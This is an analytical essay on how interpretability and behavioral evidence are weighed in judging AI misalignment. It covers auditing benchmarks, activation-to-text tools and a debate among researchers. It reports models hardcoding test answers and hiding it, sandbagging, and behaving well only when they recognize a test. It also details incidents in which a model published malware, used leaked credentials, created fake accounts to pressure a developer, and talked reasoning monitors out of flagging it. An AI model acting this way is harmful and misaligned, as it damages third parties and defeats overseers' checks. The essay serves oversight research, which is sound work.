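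Unlike Yoo's auditor, which used irrelevant evidence, the auditors in AuditBench often failed to use relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, and hid that it did so. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, yet the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. In two-thirds of the runs where auditors could themselves ask a model to continue a text, they never did. The results may differ because the tasks did. An auditor can easily cite a label it has been shown, but it needs a hypothesis to work out which behavior would explain that label.

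Internal evidence sometimes led the auditor to the right hypothesis. One model criticized AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, whose features included AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 of 16. It used the features as hints, then tested them by questioning the model. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

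Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, have since tried training models to report their own behaviors. They trained a small add-on across many models with known behaviors, then attached it to unfamiliar ones. Auditors using the add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 44% for the best white-box method in the paper's comparison. The 59% rate is about the same as the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best black-box tool.

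The add-on also produced false alarms. On models that did not sandbag, 15.8% of its responses contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 33.0% on the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game. One such claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a 10% probability of sandbagging to about 19%. With another model, which had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, the add-on's self-reports revealed 16 of 52 behaviors but never the goal behind them.

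### Internal states written out as sentences

Newer tools turn a model's activations directly into English, which makes them much easier to use but easier to mistake for causal explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

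Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time when they used the autoencoders, and under 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools.

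The descriptions can be wrong. Some mention phrases that never appeared in the text, and mistakes about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than mistakes about its input. Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods. The describing model may also fill in details from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined other tools that put activations into words and found that their descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than the target model's. On one common test, a method with no access to the target's internals also performed well.

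Rebuilding an activation shows that the description captured information in it, not that the information caused the model's behavior. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same distinction. Suppose one of these tools describes a model as "thinking about how to avoid detection" just before it gives a wrong answer. The description is observational evidence, like a probe reading, but because it sounds like a motive, a reader could easily take it as the cause of the wrong answer.

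## What safety researchers and laboratories say and do

Safety researchers have argued publicly about whether evidence from inside a model will convince anyone, and laboratories have published reports that rely partly on such evidence. The arguments are mostly predictions, often by people with a stake in the research. The reports give each laboratory's conclusions but don't show whether wording the same evidence differently would have changed them. Together, the arguments and reports still show which evidence researchers say they trust and how a causal claim can change after publication.

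### Whether internal evidence would convince decision-makers

In April 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that evidence from a model's internals alone probably won't persuade people to take strong action, such as withdrawing the model. He imagines a tool that accurately reports a model's predictions. The tool reports that an action will have very bad consequences that are unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this warning would lead to a strong response, even if theory and experiments supported the tool extremely well.

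Greenblatt expects the same reaction to a deception probe that fires more often when a model gets a fake chance to escape, and to an interpretability method that decodes deceptive reasoning. The probe result is statistical, while the decoded reasoning sounds like a cause. If he is right, causal or statistical framing matters less than whether the report includes behavior that people can recognize as bad.

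Greenblatt makes an exception for internal evidence that behavior supports fairly directly. If researchers read a model's internal reasoning, found that it looked malign, and showed that the malign parts predicted what the model did, he thinks that could be enough, even without an ablation. Internal evidence could also help explain behavior already observed. For example, if a model sabotaged alignment research, its activations might help show whether it was dangerously misaligned. He expects this kind of evidence to carry minor or moderate weight.

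Internal evidence can be useful without convincing many people. Greenblatt points out that employees who believe it could take more precautions with the model, and that a company might have committed beforehand to act on such a finding. Such a commitment would require people to judge the method before knowing whether they would like its result.

Some researchers who favor studying circuits replied that a correct account of a circuit should show how to make the model misbehave. Researchers have done something similar with an image classifier, using its internals to work out that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the classifier label it a shark. Anyone could check the result without understanding the internals. Greenblatt also expects studying internals to help find such demonstrations, but warns that a determined enough search might make any model look misaligned. The remaining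 disagreement is about how often a finding about internals will lead to a convincing demonstration.

Another reply compared probes with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has no outward symptoms because certain EEG patterns are known warning signs. The reply suggested that people might similarly trust a deception probe with a good enough track record. This argument favors statistical evidence, since a doctor can act on a reliable warning sign without knowing what produces it. Greenblatt agreed that a track record would make the probe more convincing, but perhaps not by much unless the probe had detected misalignment many times in models in real use.

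Such a record would need to be long. Suppose a probe detects 80% of deceptive models and raised no false alarms on 100 honest ones. Its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 27 and raise the probability of deception from 10% to 75%, compared with 31% for the earlier probe. But this calculation holds only if the new model resembles the 100 old ones, and researchers would struggle to find 100 advanced models they knew to be honest.

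Critics also objected that Greenblatt had asserted how decision-makers would react without showing it. One suggested looking at how governments had responded to evidence about ozone-depleting chemicals, climate change and tobacco. Bad behavior by a model may not persuade officials either. In one widely reported case, Google's Gemini told a user to kill himself. One person in the same discussion doubted that the case had influenced policy, while another had heard people who work on policy in Europe cite it. The experiments on officials' indifference to study design don't show whether behavior persuades officials more than internal evidence does, because none of them compared the two.

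### Seeing a model's thoughts

Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave internal evidence a much larger role in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios, because researchers couldn't "catch the models red-handed" having such thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others "laughably unconvincing". He suggested this might explain why the debate had become so polarized.

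The essay implies that seeing a model's deceptive thoughts would help settle the dispute, but it doesn't explain why skeptics would trust the tool that revealed them. People might trust the tool only when they liked its conclusion, as with the brain research on the death penalty. The essay and Greenblatt's argument are compatible if researchers use what they learn from a model's internals to produce behavior that anyone can recognize.

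Amodei considers mechanisms as well as correlations. For example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another leads to "Austin". He hopes for a "brain scan" that could find many kinds of problems, which developers would use as doctors use MRI, to diagnose a disease and check whether treatment is working. This vivid comparison might lead readers to assume that the tools are already as dependable as a hospital scanner, but Amodei expected "MRI for AI" to take another five to ten years.

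He also used the argument to ask governments for action. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, and he supported limits on chip exports to China partly because they might give interpretability time to mature. He opposed requiring companies to run such tests because the methods were too undeveloped to specify in law. Anthropic was investing heavily in interpretability and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it, so the essay is also a case for the company's own research.

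Amodei has a stronger argument about the limits of behavior. He compares looking for deception by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell an investigator something, but they are obviously unreliable. Tests have a similar weakness if a model can recognize them. Suppose an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time, while a misaligned one recognizes the test 90% of the time, behaves well whenever it does, and otherwise fails. If one model in ten is misaligned, the two possible results have very different effects:

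| Result | Likelihood ratio for misalignment | Probability of misalignment afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90/99, or 0.91 | 9% |
| Fail | 10/1, or 10 | 53% |

Passing a test gives an evaluator little reassurance that a model is aligned, and repeating the test won't help much if the model recognizes it every time. Greenblatt could therefore be right that bad behavior is the most convincing evidence of misalignment, even though good behavior can't establish alignment. If so, the evidence an evaluator needs to conclude that a model is aligned may be the kind that outsiders are least willing to accept.

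### Doubts about mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticizes Amodei's optimism. He objects partly to the field's name, because "mechanistic" suggests clockwork that scientists can take apart and understand step by step. He comes close to saying that causal framing has misled researchers, but he doesn't test whether the word affects anyone's judgment. Most of his evidence is about whether the methods work.

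He argues that a model whose settings fill terabytes probably can't be explained in a paragraph. If it could, engineers should be able to build a much smaller model that did the same job. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The argument about size is less persuasive when researchers want to explain only one behavior, which may depend on a small part of the model, but unusual cases are still a problem. Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found parts involved in a particular task, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. An official who reads that a developer has removed a "deception circuit" would need to know whether the removal also works on unusual prompts.

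Hendrycks's essay calls the returns from a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That now looks too harsh, since two of the methods tested in Pando modestly improved an auditor's predictions. In his preferred alternative, representation engineering, researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplify or suppress them. He doubts that researchers can list the parts and steps behind a behavior, but he still accepts causal evidence from interventions, in which they change a broad internal pattern and see whether the behavior changes.

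Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who build these tools, announced in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. They would instead try to solve safety problems directly and measure their progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence had been Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used steering to weaken the internal signals of this awareness and checked whether the model then behaved worse. People can judge the resulting behavior without interpreting the signals.

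On this approach, researchers should trust a tool if it performs well on problems where they already know the answer, whether or not it reveals a mechanism. A monitor that estimates the probability of deception should also be calibrated, so that about 30% of the models it rates as 30% likely to be deceptive turn out to be deceptive. An official could then use its estimates without deciding whether to call the signal a circuit.

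Researchers usually know whether a model is misbehaving only when they trained it to misbehave. A monitor calibrated on those models may be badly wrong about a new one. Knowing the mechanism behind the signal might help researchers judge whether it should mean the same thing in both, but mechanisms don't always carry over either, as Tan and colleagues found with their single-layer edit.

### One incident and several kinds of evidence

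In a September 2026 report, Anthropic weighed behavior, written reasoning and internal evidence in the same case. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

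In July Anthropic had said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. This was a causal claim, and it rested on what the model had written. In September Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. By then its researchers had studied the incident in several ways:

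| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the reasoning written during the incident | The model clearly treated new information as a sign of the real internet in 1% of its actions |
| Show the same information to separate copies, one piece at a time | The copies judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems |
| Add evidence of the real internet just before the model committed to its plan | Reasoning that said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
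| Ask the model whether it might be causing real harm | It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read them |
| Translate its activations into text | A "this is real" signal appeared in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called its surroundings simulated |

The third method changes what the model reads, not its internal state. If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made the attack less common. The evidence made the model express more doubt but didn't significantly change what it did, which counts against the July explanation. The belief may still have mattered somewhat, because when the researchers added a line stating outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22%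 of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Another experiment suggested that the model kept going partly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. These results support the claim that the model's recent activity helped cause it to continue, but they don't identify a circuit responsible.

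Anthropic gave the internal evidence much less weight, calling it inconclusive by itself and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. The tools that translate activations can produce false statements. These tools also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic pointed out that this may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. How much the 19% should influence a reader depends on how often the same signal appears in a model that has no doubts. For a second model involved in a similar incident, the researchers did check answers in which the model admitted that its targets were real and chose to stop. They found no reliable sign of rationalization in those answers.

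Anthropic's researchers said they trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They were less certain about internal evidence and about experiments that edited what the model read. It is reasonable to be more cautious about less familiar evidence, but written reasoning had also led to the mistaken claim in July. The ranking does not suggest that talk of mechanisms had swayed these researchers. However, they knew that METR, an independent evaluator, would investigate the same incidents, and they may have been more careful in public than they would have been in private.

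The model's explanation also misled a language model acting as a judge. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward for signs of sabotage and recklessness. These monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the model's environment was simulated and the harm wasn't real. Plausible explanations had a similar effect on JUPE's judges. Anthropic's monitors for blocking harmful actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

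### The same model in a second investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

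Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied the incident through the model's actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions. In a simulation, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model answered that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

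AISI concluded that the evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly decides that its approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. This is close to what Anthropic had called "biased reasoning" in its own incidents. The similarity suggests that Anthropic could have reached its main conclusion without looking inside the model. However, the two investigations were not fully independent, because AISI and Anthropic worked closely together and shared their findings.

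Järviniemi and colleagues were more cautious about causes in the model's training. They thought that alignment training might carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but said that testing this would require detailed information about the training. Their experiments showed which changes to the model's information affected its behavior, but not why training had produced that behavior.

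Newer models behaved better in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this awareness might partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results. Good behavior is consistent with either explanation, so evidence from inside the model could be decisive. Researchers could weaken the internal signals of evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the attacks returned.

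### What other people repeated

Anthropic's July explanation was still circulating after the company had revised it. The day after the September report came out, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". The instructions did wrongly say that there was no internet access, but Anthropic had just withdrawn the claim that the model believed this. Stan's version is also simpler than the new account, in which the model misread evidence in ways that favored continuing and might have continued anyway.

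Other coverage led with the behavior. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, introduced the news as a fourth case of a model accessing outside systems without authorization. XenoSpectrum's headline for the AISI incident was about the fake accounts and the malicious code. In their executive summary, Järviniemi and colleagues included one finding from Anthropic's September report, that biased reasoning can mislead monitors, and did not mention the internal signals.

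All of this fits Greenblatt's prediction that internal evidence would play a supporting role at most, but it is a weak test of that prediction. An attack on real companies would have been news whatever the activations showed, and Anthropic itself had called its internal evidence weak. A case with strong internal evidence and no visible misbehavior would be a better test. The coverage does show how a careful qualification can fail to reach readers, since someone who read only Stan's sentence would have come away with an explanation that the investigators no longer accepted.

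### How far Anthropic relies on its tools

Amodei's essay set a goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now focused more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and more tractable to translate its internal activity into text. Tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

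The team has moved in the direction that Hendrycks and Nanda recommended, though partly because it expects to need internal evidence more. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's investigators had said in September that written reasoning was one of the two kinds of evidence they trusted most. If it becomes less informative, evaluators will more often have to choose between internal evidence that they don't fully trust and behavior that a model may adjust when it recognizes a test.

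Lindsey also said the change was motivated by the need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment." Explaining those causes to the public requires evidence that monitoring does not. If the description "building a justification for continuing" tends to appear before harmful actions, a monitor can use it as a warning, but Anthropic would need an intervention to tell the public that what it describes caused those actions.
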